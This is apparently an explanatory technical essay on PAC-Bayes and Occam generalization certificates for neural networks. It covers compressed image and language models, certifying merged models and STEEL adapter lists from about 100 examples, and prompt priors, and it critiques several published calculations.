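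With 1.2 million training images, Zhou and colleagues certified an error of at most 96.5%, just below the 99.9% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. They used a version of Catoni's bound, which is much tighter than the square-root form when the divergence is large compared with the sample size. The network misclassified 35% of the training images, and the square-root form would have given a vacuous limit of about 126%. On the ten MNIST digits, Zhou and colleagues compressed a 431,000-parameter network to 6.23 KiB and certified an error of at most 46%.

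### Fitting the prior on part of the data

The certificates became much tighter when the prior was a trained network. For a small image network on MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certified an error of at most 21.7% with a random prior and at most 1.55% with a prior trained on part of the 60,000 training images. For CIFAR-10, they trained the prior of a 15-layer network with about 13 million parameters on 35,000 images and computed the bound on the other 15,000. The bound was 16.7% and the test error was 14.8%.

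The prior in the CIFAR-10 experiment already had a test error of 14.9%, so the step from prior to posterior barely improved it. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) object that such a bound is little more than a validation-set check on the prior. It is a valid certificate, but it doesn't explain why the prior generalises, because the bound doesn't use the first 35,000 photographs.

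### Training in a small subspace

Lotfi and colleagues therefore looked for better compression. They kept the network's starting weights $\theta_0$ fixed and trained only a short list of numbers $w$:

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw.$$

The matrix $P$ is random and fixed in advance, and it lets the few hundred or few thousand entries of $w$ change millions of weights. The engineer can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$ from a random seed, so only $w$ counts towards the description length. Training also rounds the entries of $w$ to a few learned values, and the engineer stores them with a code that gives shorter strings to more common values. The engineer can adjust the number of entries in $w$ to the difficulty of the task.

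The best MNIST network took up 0.38 KB and had a certified error of 11.6%. On CIFAR-10, the certified error was 58.2% when the starting weights $\theta_0$ were random. It fell to 35.1% when $\theta_0$ came from a network trained on ImageNet, because the network no longer had to learn from CIFAR-10 what it had already learned from ImageNet. On ImageNet, the certified error was still about 94%.

### Language models

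A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) certified GPT-2-type models with 124 million to 849 million parameters. Their method, SubLoRA, combines LoRA with subspace training by computing the two thin matrices of each LoRA update from a short list of trained numbers.

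Tokens in the same document are not independent, so the bound treats whole documents as the examples. The training text, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens. For the 124-million-parameter model, the certified next-token error was 96.4%, compared with 99.99% for guessing at random from the vocabulary. Compressing the models this much often made them produce ungrammatical text.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the independence assumption with an inequality for sequences in which each token may depend on the earlier ones, so every token counts as an example. Using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the paper certified a next-token error of 58.3% for LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, after reducing its weights to about 2 bits each. The compressed model takes roughly 140 billion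 bits to describe, but this adds only about 20 percentage points to the certified error because the dataset is so large.

The 58.3% is an upper limit on the model's average error in predicting redrawn tokens. At every point in the training text, the preceding words stay the same and the next token is drawn afresh from the process that generated the text. The limit doesn't cover passages outside the dataset or error on a new task, such as classifying retinal images. It is still informative because many different words could plausibly continue most passages, so a model cannot do well by memory alone. For GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the same kind of quantity, measured in bits per token, had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

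### The cost of what was learned

In all these methods, the certified gap depends on how much information the model took from the sample, and a large network can take very little. Dziugaite and Roy trained the same design, with about 470,000 parameters, on true and on random labels. With true labels, the KL divergence was 5,144 nats and the certificate was 16.1%. With random labels, the divergence was 201,131 nats and the certificate was 135%, which is vacuous. A network with five times as many parameters, trained on the true labels, had a divergence of 8,558 nats.

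Compression experiments are consistent with this. Zhou and colleagues trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. Deleting half the weights did little harm to any version's training accuracy, but as more were deleted, accuracy fell faster in networks that had memorised more random labels. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled all the labels in 2022, every subspace size gave an error limit of 100%. A small subspace couldn't fit the labels, and one large enough to fit them took more bits to describe than the training data.

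### Why 100 examples were still too few

The table below shows what the certified gap would be with the clinic's 100 photographs if the model learned as much information as in each of five of these results. Each gap uses the square-root form at 95% confidence.

| Result | Information learned (nats) | Nats per example in the original sample | Certified gap with 100 examples (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
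| Lotfi and colleagues, MNIST, 2022 | 2,100 | 0.04 | 330 |
| Dziugaite and Roy, two groups of digits | 5,144 | 0.09 | 510 |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, MNIST, random prior | 6,200 | 0.10 | 560 |
| Zhou and colleagues, ImageNet | 2.0 million | 1.7 | 10,000 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, LLaMA2-70B, 2024 | 97 billion | 0.08 | 2.2 million |

The Seeger form doesn't make these certificates non-vacuous on 100 examples. Even with ten equally common classes and no training errors, it guarantees better accuracy than guessing only if the divergence is below about 220 nats. The most compact network in the table has a divergence nearly ten times that limit. With the smallest divergence that Dziugaite and Roy obtained, certifying an error rate below 50% would take about 9,100 examples.

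An engineer with 100 examples could train fewer parameters, but a network that starts from random weights has to learn from the sample what edges and shapes look like before it can learn about disease. If its description were too short, it would fit the sample badly, which would raise the empirical risk.

Data-dependent priors have a different problem, which is that 70 photographs could hardly train a good prior from scratch. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found even 25,000 images too few for a competitive prior on CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the divergence between prior and posterior was only about 5 nats. If an engineer could keep that divergence and a 15% error rate while using 70 photographs for the prior and 30 for the bound, the Seeger certificate would be about 58%.

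Since 2025, researchers have extended these methods to samples of about 100 examples by starting from models that already contain most of the necessary knowledge. They then use the sample only to set a few merging weights, choose from a fixed list or fit a heavily compressed adapter.

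## How can a merged model be certified from 100 examples?

An engineer who merges models already trained by others only needs the sample to choose the merging weights. Kim and colleagues used this to certify an image model with 88 million parameters and a language model with 7 billion, adapting each on 100 labelled examples per task. With one or seven merging weights, most of their certificates bounded the error below 100% without changing how the merging method learns. Models with 196 merging weights were often more accurate, but their certificates were vacuous until the researchers changed how the method learns.

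### How many numbers the sample has to set

Most merging methods work with task vectors. A task vector is what fine-tuning added to a pretrained model, that is, the fine-tuned parameters minus the original ones: $\tau_k=\theta_k-\theta_{\text{pre}}$. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) adds several task vectors to the pretrained model with one common weight $\lambda$:

$$\theta_m=\theta_{\text{pre}}+\lambda\,(\tau_1+\dots+\tau_k).$$

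With a single task vector and $\lambda=1$, this gives back the fine-tuned model. With several, the vectors can interfere, because one may increase a parameter that another decreases. To reduce this interference, TIES-Merging resets the small changes in each task vector to zero, picks a sign for each parameter, and merges only the changes with that sign. For example, if three task vectors change a parameter by +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1, TIES drops the −0.1. TIES still has only one weight to learn.

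*AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives each task vector its own weight. A layer-wise version gives each task vector a separate weight in each layer, on the grounds that early layers tend to learn general features and later layers more specific ones. On eight image tasks with the CLIP model ViT-B/32, average accuracy was 69.1% for Task Arithmetic, 72.9% for TIES and 80.1% for AdaMerging, compared with 88.9% for a model trained on all eight tasks together.

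Yang and colleagues wanted one model that could do all eight tasks, and the pool of models to merge included one fine-tuned on each of them. They learned the weights from unlabelled test images, by making the merged model's answers as confident as possible. Kim and colleagues used the same four methods for a harder problem. They removed the target task's own model from the pool, which left seven, and fitted the weights on 100 labelled examples of the target task. The sample then has to set

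- 1 weight for Task Arithmetic or TIES,
- 7 weights for task-wise AdaMerging,
- 7 × 28 = 196 weights for layer-wise AdaMerging.

The 88 million parameters of each model in the pool don't loosen the certificate, as long as nobody used the 100 examples to train or select those models. Dalili and Mahdavi (2025), in *Model Merging via Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, explain that guarantees for merged models are usually hard to prove because the original training data are typically unavailable and come from very different distributions. Neither problem arises here, because the certificate covers only the target task and needs only the target sample. The error rate still depends heavily on the quality of the pool. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, give a theoretical account of why merging can fail badly when the source models have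 trained too long on their own tasks.

### From merging weights to a certificate

Kim and colleagues apply the PAC-Bayes bounds to the merging weights instead of the network's parameters. For a method with several weights, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Before seeing the sample, the engineer chooses a Gaussian prior over the merging weights. Its centre gives every model in the pool the same weight, and its variance is 0.05 per weight.
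2. The merging method runs as usual on the 100 examples and produces a set of weights.
3. The posterior is a Gaussian centred on those weights, with the same variance of 0.05.
4. The engineer draws several sets of weights from the posterior, builds a merged model from each, and averages their errors on the 100 examples.
5. The Seeger form turns this average and the KL divergence into a certificate.

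Because the two variances are equal, the divergence depends only on how far the weights moved:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|\mu_Q-\mu_P\|^2}{2\times 0.05}=10\,\|\mu_Q-\mu_P\|^2,$$

where $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ are the centres of the prior and posterior. A variance of 0.05 is a standard deviation of about 0.22, and moving all seven weights that far costs 3.5 nats. The size of the network doesn't appear in the formula.

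The certificate covers a Gibbs predictor, which here draws new merging weights for each photograph. With seven task vectors of 88 million numbers each, building a model takes about 600 million multiplications per photograph, before the model is even run. Kim and colleagues' procedure returns the central merging weights along with the certificate, but the certificate doesn't cover the single model with those weights.

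#### Searching for a lower certificate

Ordinary merging methods don't account for how far the weights move from the prior. If the resulting certificate is too high, the engineer can search for the weights with the lowest certificate instead of those with the fewest training errors. The number of errors changes in jumps as the weights change, so it has no useful gradient. Kim and colleagues therefore use evolutionary search, which generates a batch of candidate weights, computes a certificate for each, and concentrates the next batch near those with lower certificates.

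The search doesn't weaken the PAC-Bayes bound, but it can favour a candidate whose training error was underestimated by chance in step 4. The engineer should therefore re-estimate the chosen candidate's training error from fresh draws.

#### Learning the prior from half the sample

Equal weights may be a poor starting point, especially when there are 196 of them, so Kim and colleagues also try a data-dependent prior. They learn this prior by merging on the first 50 examples, then use the other 50 for the certificate search and the bound.

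#### Certifying one fixed merge

The engineer can avoid the Gibbs predictor by choosing from a list of merges. For Task Arithmetic, Kim and colleagues spread 20 to 100 values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and gave each the same prior weight. The certificate then applies to a single merged model that always gives the same answer to the same photograph. They report non-vacuous certificates that are somewhat looser than those for the randomised merges, and only slightly looser for long lists than for short ones.

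Even this small penalty may be unnecessary. With $M$ candidates and 100 examples, the Occam bound gives a certified gap of $\sqrt{\ln(M/\delta)/200}$. With the same 100 examples and zero divergence, the square-root PAC-Bayes bound gives $\sqrt{\ln(100/\delta)/198}$. An engineer can therefore choose among 100 values of $\lambda$ and still have a slightly smaller gap than a Gibbs predictor whose posterior equals its prior. Step 4 is also unnecessary, because the engineer only has to count one model's errors.

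The certificate becomes looser as the number of weights grows. With five possible values for each of seven weights, there are 78,125 possible merges, and the certified gap is 26.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 196 weights, the gap is 83 points even if each weight can take only two values.

### Results for image models

The pool had one model for each of eight datasets, which covered cars, satellite or aerial photographs (two datasets), German traffic signs, general scenes, house numbers, handwritten digits and textures. Each dataset served in turn as the target task, with the other seven models available for merging. Kim and colleagues measured the actual error on large labelled sets that were not used for the certificate.

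Results on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite photographs in ten land-use classes, show the main trade-off. The KL column in the table below is calculated from the paper's published figures rather than reported there.

| Method on EuroSAT | Merging weights | KL divergence (nats) | Training error | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | 1 | 0.1 | 50.8% | 45.6% | 70.4% |
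| TIES | 1 | 0.1 | 56.8% | 49.6% | 75.6% |
| Task-wise AdaMerging | 7 | 3.4 | 41.0% | 34.6% | 64.9% |
| Task-wise, with certificate search | 7 | 3.0 | 37.6% | 34.1% | 61.3% |
| Layer-wise AdaMerging | 196 | 854 | 20.8% | 29.2% | 100.0% |
| Layer-wise, with certificate search | 196 | 2.4 | 52.8% | 47.1% | 74.4% |
| Layer-wise, with certificate search and learned prior | 196 | 0.1 | 21.2% | 33.3% | 48.3% |

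For most rows, we can calculate the divergence from the square-root bound, which Kim and colleagues report beside the Seeger certificate. For task-wise AdaMerging, this bound is 65.3%, which is 24.3 points above the training error. Squaring 0.243 and multiplying by $2(n-1)=198$ gives 11.7 nats for the divergence and the confidence term together. Subtracting the 8.3 nats of the confidence term leaves a divergence of 3.4 nats. For layer-wise AdaMerging, the square-root bound is 229.5%, and the same calculation gives a divergence of 854 nats.

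The layer-wise divergence is about 250 times the task-wise divergence, although there are only 28 times as many weights. The rest of the difference comes from how far the weights moved. By the formula above, the seven task-wise weights moved about one standard deviation each on average, and the 196 layer-wise weights moved about three. The divergence grows with the square of this distance, so each layer-wise weight added about nine times as much to it.

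Searching for a low certificate reduced the layer-wise divergence from 854 nats to 2.4 by keeping all 196 weights close to their starting values. This prevented overfitting but also most of the learning. The test error rose from 29.2% to 47.1%, which is worse than Task Arithmetic with its single weight.

With a learned prior, the layer-wise method had a fairly low error and the best certificate in the table, 48.3%. Solving the Seeger form for the divergence, with 50 examples, gives about 0.1 nats, so the posterior hardly moved from the prior. The divergence was below 0.6 nats on the other four datasets in this comparison. Nearly all the learning therefore used the first 50 examples, and the other 50 served mostly to check the result. Lotfi and colleagues made the same objection to learned priors on CIFAR-10.

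Compared with certificate search alone, the learned prior improved the layer-wise certificate on EuroSAT, handwritten digits and house numbers, but worsened it on traffic signs (from 81.9% to 86.1%) and textures (from 66.3% to 75.5%).

An engineer who tries all seven methods in the table and reports only the lowest certificate must also divide the failure probability among them. This adds $\ln 7\approx 1.9$ nats and raises the 48.3% to about 51.7%.

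#### When the pool has something to offer

How much merging improved the model depended on the target task. The table compares CLIP before any adaptation with task-wise AdaMerging.

| Target task | Test error before merging | Test error after task-wise merging |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 51.8% | 13.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 68.4% | 34.6% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 53.8% | 34.6% |
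| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 67.5% | 63.8% |
| Textures (DTD) | 56.7% | 56.9% |

The three tasks with large gains each had a close relative in the pool. The digit and house-number tasks had each other's models, and EuroSAT had a model trained on aerial photographs. Nothing else in the pool resembled traffic signs. Textures gained nothing from task-wise merging, though TIES reduced the error to 46.6%. A related model doesn't guarantee a large gain. The error on RESISC45, the aerial-photograph dataset, fell only from 39.3% to 37.3%, even with the EuroSAT model in the pool. This suggests that models for cars and street signs would probably do little to help a clinic sort retinal images, while models trained on other eye images might help a lot.

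Kim and colleagues leave RESISC45, cars and general scenes out of their main results because merging hardly improved the model on these tasks, so there was no successful learning to certify. In the full results, which are in an appendix, the certificates for these three tasks are valid and mostly below 100%, but at best slightly better than the one for unadapted CLIP. On each of the other five tasks, the best merged certificate was between 7 and 38 points lower than the unadapted one and well below the error rate of guessing.

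#### The effect of the chosen variance

Kim and colleagues repeated the layer-wise certificate search with four variances from 0.025 to 0.2 and concluded that the choice makes little difference. On EuroSAT the certificates were between 71.2% and 74.4%. On RESISC45 they ranged from 59.3% to 69.6%, although the test error stayed between 40.4% and 42.2%. Most of that range comes from the training error, which was 49.0% at a variance of 0.05 and about 39% at the variances on either side. Different samples of 100 images, or noise in step 4, would explain this jump better than the change in variance.

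#### Certified gaps with more data

Kim and colleagues also gave task-wise merging up to 4,000 labelled images per task and report that the certificate can come within 5 percentage points of the training error on all five datasets. This is consistent with the square-root form of the formula, which at a divergence of 3.4 nats gives a gap of 6.1 points with 2,000 examples and 4.4 points with 4,000. With 4,000 examples, the gap stays within 5 points if the divergence is below about 8 nats, which is easy with seven weights.

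A model can have a small certified gap and still have a high error rate. After the certificate search on 100 traffic-sign images, the task-wise model still misclassified 64.5% of new signs. Setting seven numbers may not be enough to produce a model that classifies traffic signs well from the available models, however many images the engineer uses. With 4,000 labelled images, an engineer could also do ordinary fine-tuning on some and test on the rest.

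### Do the calculations hold up?

The published certificates appear to use a stricter confidence level than the paper states. For an unadapted model, whose divergence is zero, the square-root form should add 19.6 percentage points at the stated $\delta=0.05$. The published rows add 20.5 points, which corresponds to $\delta=0.025$, though an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm would have the same effect. The revised version of the paper, which adds experiments with a second language model, also has rows with the 20.5-point addition. The certificates still hold at 95% confidence and are less than a point higher than they need to be.

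A more serious problem lies in step 4. The estimate of the Gibbs predictor's training error needs its own upper confidence limit, but the procedure inserts the estimate into the bound as if it were exact. With ten draws, Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence requires a correction of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\times 10}}\approx 0.39.$$

Adding 39 points to the task-wise training error on EuroSAT raises the certificate from 64.9% to about 94%, which is worse than the 90% error expected from guessing among ten classes. The true average error is very unlikely to be 39 points from the estimate, since merges drawn from the same posterior probably make similar numbers of errors. But a certificate must also cover unlikely cases, and ten draws are too few to rule this one out.

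The remedy is to take more draws, which requires computing time but no additional labels. With 1,000 draws, Hoeffding's inequality gives a correction of 3.9 points. For the task-wise EuroSAT model, the corrected certificate would be about 68.5%, assuming the same training error. The two failure probabilities add up, so the overall confidence would be at least 92.5% if the bound itself holds with 97.5% confidence.

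The tables also make some comparisons look better than they are, because they give a certificate of 100% whenever the square-root form exceeds 100%, even if the Seeger form is lower. This makes no difference for the layer-wise image models, where the Seeger form gives more than 99.99% anyway, but it does for some unadapted language models. One of them answered 81% of the examples in a navigation task incorrectly. Its certificate is listed as 100%, but the Seeger form gives about 93.3%, so the improvement from merging on that task is about 35 points, not the published 41.6.

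### Language models compared with a coin toss

For language tasks, Kim and colleagues merged Mistral-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it that specialise in mathematics, programming and general assistance. They used Task Arithmetic, so they had to set only one weight from the 100 examples. The tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems that were difficult for language models when it appeared in 2022. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models already exceeded 90% accuracy on the collection by early 2025.

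Kazemi and colleagues also criticise the collection because guessing can score well on it. Eight of its 23 tasks have only two possible answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives examples from two of them. In Boolean Expressions, the model decides whether "not ( ( not not True ) )" is true or false. In Causal Judgement, it reads a short story and predicts whether a typical person would say that one event caused another.

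The main results include seven of the two-choice tasks. On these, a certificate has to be below 50% to guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss.

| Two-choice task | Test error of Mistral-7B alone | Test error after merging | Certificate after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbaton (order of adjectives) | 26.0% | 23.9% | 35.7% |
| Boolean Expressions | 24.7% | 24.7% | 36.8% |
| Sports Understanding | 23.3% | 20.0% | 42.9% |
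| Navigate | 76.0% | 49.2% | 58.4% |
| Snarks (sarcasm) | 64.1% | 39.2% | 60.3% |
| Causal Judgement | 94.3% | 45.1% | 65.5% |
| Formal Fallacies | 100.0% | 43.3% | 67.8% |

Only three of the seven certificates are better than a coin toss. All three would stay below 50% after a correction for 1,000 draws, which would raise the highest, for Sports Understanding, to about 47%. None would stay below 50% with the correction for ten draws.

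On these three tasks, Mistral-7B was already much better than chance before merging, and merging changed its test error by at most about 3 points. Hoeffding's inequality could have certified the original model, since it had not been adapted to the sample. At 97.5% confidence, this gives error bounds of 34.6% for Hyperbaton, 32.6% for Boolean Expressions and 40.6% for Sports Understanding, each lower than the merged model's certificate. Kim and colleagues find that merging gives better certificates than the unadapted model, but they certify the unadapted model with the PAC-Bayes formula, which includes an extra $\ln n$ term that is unnecessary for a fixed model. On all five image tasks in the main results, however, the best merged certificate is lower than a Hoeffding bound for unadapted CLIP.

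The large gains are in the other four rows. Mistral-7B got none of the Formal Fallacies questions right, although random guessing would get about half. To misjudge every argument, it would have to understand them very well. It is much more likely that its answers were not in the format the scoring program expected, and that merging with models trained to follow instructions corrected this. After merging, the error rates on these four tasks were still between 39% and 49%, so there is little sign that the merged model could reason its way to the answers.

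The test sets are also small. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), Causal Judgement has 187 questions, which leaves at most 87 for testing after the engineer takes 100 for adaptation. With so few test questions, an error rate of 45.1% is less than one standard error below 50%.

In four other tasks in the main results, the model has to work out the order of three, five or seven objects, or keep track of three objects as people swap them. All four certificates are worse than guessing. On the two tasks with three possible answers, the merged model's measured error is also worse than guessing, at 70.5% and 74.7% compared with 66.7%.

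#### Which tasks the main results include

Kim and colleagues tried 27 tasks and subtasks with Mistral-7B. Their main results include 15 of these, which they describe as the cases in which merging improved on the original model, and the full results are again in an appendix. The selection doesn't quite match that description, since it includes Boolean Expressions, where test error did not change, and omits a task on finding errors in translations, where merging reduced the error from 100% to 80.5%.

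The choice of tasks for the main results matches the certificates more closely. All 15 tasks in the main results have a published certificate below 100%, while 10 of the 12 omitted tasks have one of exactly 100%. The omissions don't invalidate any individual certificate, and an engineer who got a high certificate on a new task would know that the method had not worked. But someone who reads only the main results will overestimate how often merging gives an informative certificate.

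The revised paper repeats the experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Merging lowered its test error on 13 of the 27 tasks, raised it on 13 and left it unchanged on one. On the eight two-choice tasks, every certificate for the merged model was above 50%, and the lowest was 55.6%, for Boolean Expressions.

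## Can a model be certified by choosing from a fixed set of adapters or prompts?

An engineer can certify an adapted model with fewer than 100 examples by choosing it from a list fixed before seeing those examples. Kim and colleagues did this with lists of 20 to 100 merging weights. Rezk and colleagues use a list of 20,000 adapters, and other groups treat prompts, the written instructions a model receives with each input, as a similar list. In each case, the certificate covers a single model rather than a Gibbs predictor.

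### How STEEL draws up its list

Rezk and colleagues call their method STEEL, for Sample ThEn Evaluate Learner. In their image experiments, each new task is to tell apart five classes, such as five species of bird, using 16 labelled photographs of each. The method has four steps.

1. The researchers make 10,000 earlier tasks by repeatedly picking five other classes from the same dataset, and train one adapter for each task. An adapter here is a set of 1,024 numbers that act as two extra words in front of the class name in CLIP's text input.
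2. They train a diffusion model on these adapters. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from examples, after which they can turn pure noise into new examples. Image generators use them to produce pictures, but this one produces adapters.
3. They draw 20,000 adapters from the diffusion model and store them.
4. When the 80 photographs of a new task arrive, they test every stored adapter on them and keep the one with the fewest errors.

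The first three steps use no data from the new task, so the 20,000 adapters are a finite set of candidates with equal prior weight. The last step takes 30 to 60 seconds and requires no gradient training.

The proof does not require the diffusion model. An engineer could choose directly from the 10,000 trained adapters, as Rezk and colleagues also did. With 16 examples per class, this gave an average accuracy of 77.8% over four datasets, compared with 79.0% for STEEL. But the shorter list has a certified gap 0.8 percentage points smaller, which offsets most of STEEL's accuracy advantage in the certificate. The diffusion model also takes less storage than thousands of separate adapters.

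### What 20,000 candidates cost

STEEL uses the union bound for a finite set. With $n=80$, 20,000 candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the certified gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(20{,}000/0.05)}{2\times 80}}=\sqrt{\frac{12.9}{160}}\approx 0.284,$$

or 28.4 percentage points. Doubling the list to 40,000 raises the gap only to 29.1 points. A single model settled beforehand would have a gap of 13.7 points, so the freedom to choose among 20,000 adapters costs 14.7 points.

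The number of examples matters much more than the number of candidates. With one photograph per class, the gap is 114 points, so no certificate can be useful. With four per class, the gap is 57 points, so a candidate that makes few training errors can be certified as better than guessing. In the experiments, the median certificate also became non-vacuous at four examples per class.

Rezk and colleagues could have obtained lower certificates from the same data by replacing the square-root form of the union bound with the small-kl form, $\mathrm{kl}(\hat L\,\|\,L)\le\ln(M/\delta)/n$. For a candidate with 6 errors on 80 photographs, this lowers the certificate from 35.9% to 30.7%. Adapters from one diffusion model also probably agree on most photographs, and Rezk and colleagues suggest discounting similar candidates as future work.

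### Results on images

The table shows results with 16 examples per class. A task counts as certified if its certificate is below the 80% error of guessing.

| Dataset | Tasks certified | Median certificate | STEEL's accuracy | Accuracy after gradient fine-tuning | Accuracy of unadapted CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100% | 36% | 88.4% | 90.3% | 83.8% |
| Flowers | 100% | 40% | 84.9% | 95.9% | 81.1% |
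| Textures | 100% | 42% | 81.5% | 88.0% | 67.3% |
| Aircraft | 97.5% | 61% | 61.4% | 65.6% | 47.4% |

Restricting the choice to a fixed list lowers accuracy by between 2 points (on birds) and 11 points (on flowers). With only one example per class, however, STEEL is more accurate, averaging 73.2% against 72.1% for gradient fine-tuning, which must fit 1,024 parameters to five photographs.

Rezk and colleagues obtained no certificate below 255% for gradient fine-tuning. They computed the certificates from description length, counting one unit per trained number. They treat this as the shortest possible code, but training fewer numbers, or making them depend on one another, could allow a shorter one. The result therefore rules out certifying ordinary fine-tuning with this bound, but leaves open whether another method could certify an adapter trained by gradient descent.

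Larger samples bring the certificate much closer to the test error. Rezk and colleagues drew candidates from the diffusion model trained on the bird dataset and applied them to bird photographs from a different collection, iNaturalist. With 128 examples per class, the certificate was 6 percentage points above the test error. Candidates can be less accurate if the earlier tasks come from a different source, but the certificate stays valid, as it does with any badly chosen prior.

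### Compared with leaving CLIP alone

Choosing from the list adds 14.7 points to STEEL's error bound, so STEEL has a better certificate than unadapted CLIP only if its training error is more than 14.7 points lower. This is nearly impossible on birds, where unadapted CLIP's error rate is only 16.2%.

Rezk and colleagues publish certificates for unadapted CLIP of 30% on birds, 43% on flowers, 53% on textures and 71% on aircraft, so STEEL does better on all but birds. The last three figures look too high. Adding the 13.7-point Hoeffding term to CLIP's published average errors gives 29.9%, 32.5%, 46.4% and 66.2%, and only the first agrees with the published certificate. The published certificates are medians over many tasks, but that would hardly explain a 10-point difference on flowers. By this calculation, STEEL's certificates are lower than CLIP's on textures and aircraft, by about 5 points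 each, but higher on birds and flowers.

STEEL's actual accuracy is higher than CLIP's on all four datasets. With 80 examples, the allowance for choosing hides most of that improvement.

### Personalised language tasks

Rezk and colleagues also tested STEEL on LaMP, a benchmark in which every user is a separate task. For each earlier user, they trained an adapter of 2,592 numbers on top of Flan-T5, a small language model, and they drew 10,000 candidate adapters from a diffusion model. New users had their own labelled examples, up to 256 of them in two of the three tasks.

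| Task | Earlier users | Users certified | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging films | 3,820 | 65% | 80% |
| Predicting product ratings | 20,000 | 15% | 93% |
| Writing titles for scholarly papers | 9,682 | 99% | 81% |

STEEL performed about as well as gradient fine-tuning here. On film tagging, for instance, its accuracy was 63.7% against 63.3%.

The shares of certified users exaggerate the differences between the tasks. The median certificate for ratings is below 100%, yet only 15% of users count as certified, so Rezk and colleagues must have applied a stricter threshold, probably the 80% error rate expected from guessing among five ratings. Title writing has no guessing rate, and any certificate below 100% seems to count for that task. Only the film-tagging certificates limit an error rate. Those for titles limit the shortfall in word overlap with the real title, and those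 for ratings limit the distance between the model's output scores and the correct rating.

### Two other ways to use earlier tasks

LoRA-Hub picks 20 adapters at random from those trained on earlier tasks and learns how much of each to combine, so it is closely related to model merging. It certified 32% of users on film tagging, 5% on ratings and 64% on titles. Rezk and colleagues counted at least one unit of complexity for each combining weight. With 20 weights, the total including the confidence term is 29 nats, compared with 12.2 for a choice among 10,000 candidates.

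The LoRA-Hub certificates are also too favourable. One bit can only distinguish two values, but LoRA-Hub lets each weight take any value between −1.5 and 1.5. To get a valid certificate, the engineer would have to round the weights and measure the training error again.

Meta-PB uses the earlier tasks to learn a Gaussian PAC-Bayes prior over adapter parameters. Rezk and colleagues adapted it from a method by Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert. With 16 examples per class, Meta-PB certified 97.5% of bird tasks, 50% of texture tasks, 10% of flower tasks and no aircraft tasks.

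Meta-PB's median certificate on birds was 0.55, compared with STEEL's 0.36, but the two certificates bound different losses. Meta-PB's bounds the cross-entropy, a training loss that also depends on how confident the model is. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, while the standard PAC-Bayes formula assumes a loss between 0 and 1. Rezk and colleagues leave Meta-PB out of one chart because the losses differ, but still compare the certificates in their table.

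A learned prior works best when all tasks have similar solutions. *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations* (Leblanc, Bazinet and colleagues, 2024) measured the KL divergence for Zakerinia and colleagues' original method. It was 64 nats when each task was to read handwritten digits with a different set of 100 pixels swapped. It was 661 nats when each task was to tell apart a different pair of digits, because no single prior was close to all the solutions. STEEL avoids this problem by using different candidates to cover different solutions.

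### What would break the proof

Because the list must not depend on the certifying sample, the following shortcuts would make STEEL's certificate invalid:

- generating adapters that suit the new photographs, or drawing several lists and reporting only the best one;
- discarding the candidates that do badly on the sample and counting only the rest in $M$;
- improving the winning adapter with a few steps of gradient training, since the result is no longer on the list;
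- including photographs from the certifying sample among the earlier tasks.

Choosing the number of candidates, $M$, after seeing the results is a less obvious mistake. Rezk and colleagues plot the certificate against $M$. On flowers it keeps falling up to a large number of candidates, while on textures it is lowest at quite a small number and then rises, because the penalty grows faster than the training error falls. An engineer who picks the lowest point has used the sample to choose $M$. To correct for this, the engineer can list the possible values of $M$ beforehand and divide the failure probability among them. With ten possible values, this adds 2.3 nats and raises the gap for 20,000 candidates from 28.4 to 30.8 points.

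The bound holds for the chosen adapter even if the search does not fully test every candidate. For the language tasks, Rezk and colleagues grouped similar adapters into clusters and fully tested only the most promising ones, so they may have missed the best candidate.

The practical obstacle is the supply of earlier tasks. The 10,000 image tasks all came from one labelled dataset, each using a random selection of its classes. A clinic would need a similar source of eye tasks, such as a large public collection of retinal photographs covering many conditions. Each adapter took 10 to 15 seconds to train, or roughly 28 to 42 hours for all 10,000 on one graphics processor, and the diffusion model took another 24 hours.

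### Prompts as a ready-made list

Prompts are already discrete, so they need no diffusion model. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses short text prompts, one per class, that CLIP compares with each image. A greedy search builds each text one token at a time, trying all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary and keeping the one that gives the fewest training errors.

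If all prompts have equal prior weight $P(h)$, there are too many of them for a small sample to give a useful certificate. With ten tokens for each of ten classes and a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, the complexity term $\ln(1/P(h))$ is $100\ln 49{,}408\approx 1{,}081$ nats. But nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and a language model can give more weight to those that read like ordinary text. Akinwande and colleagues use LLaMA-7B as the prior. They set $P(h)$ to the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to the prompt's tokens, so a predictable prompt has a smaller complexity term.

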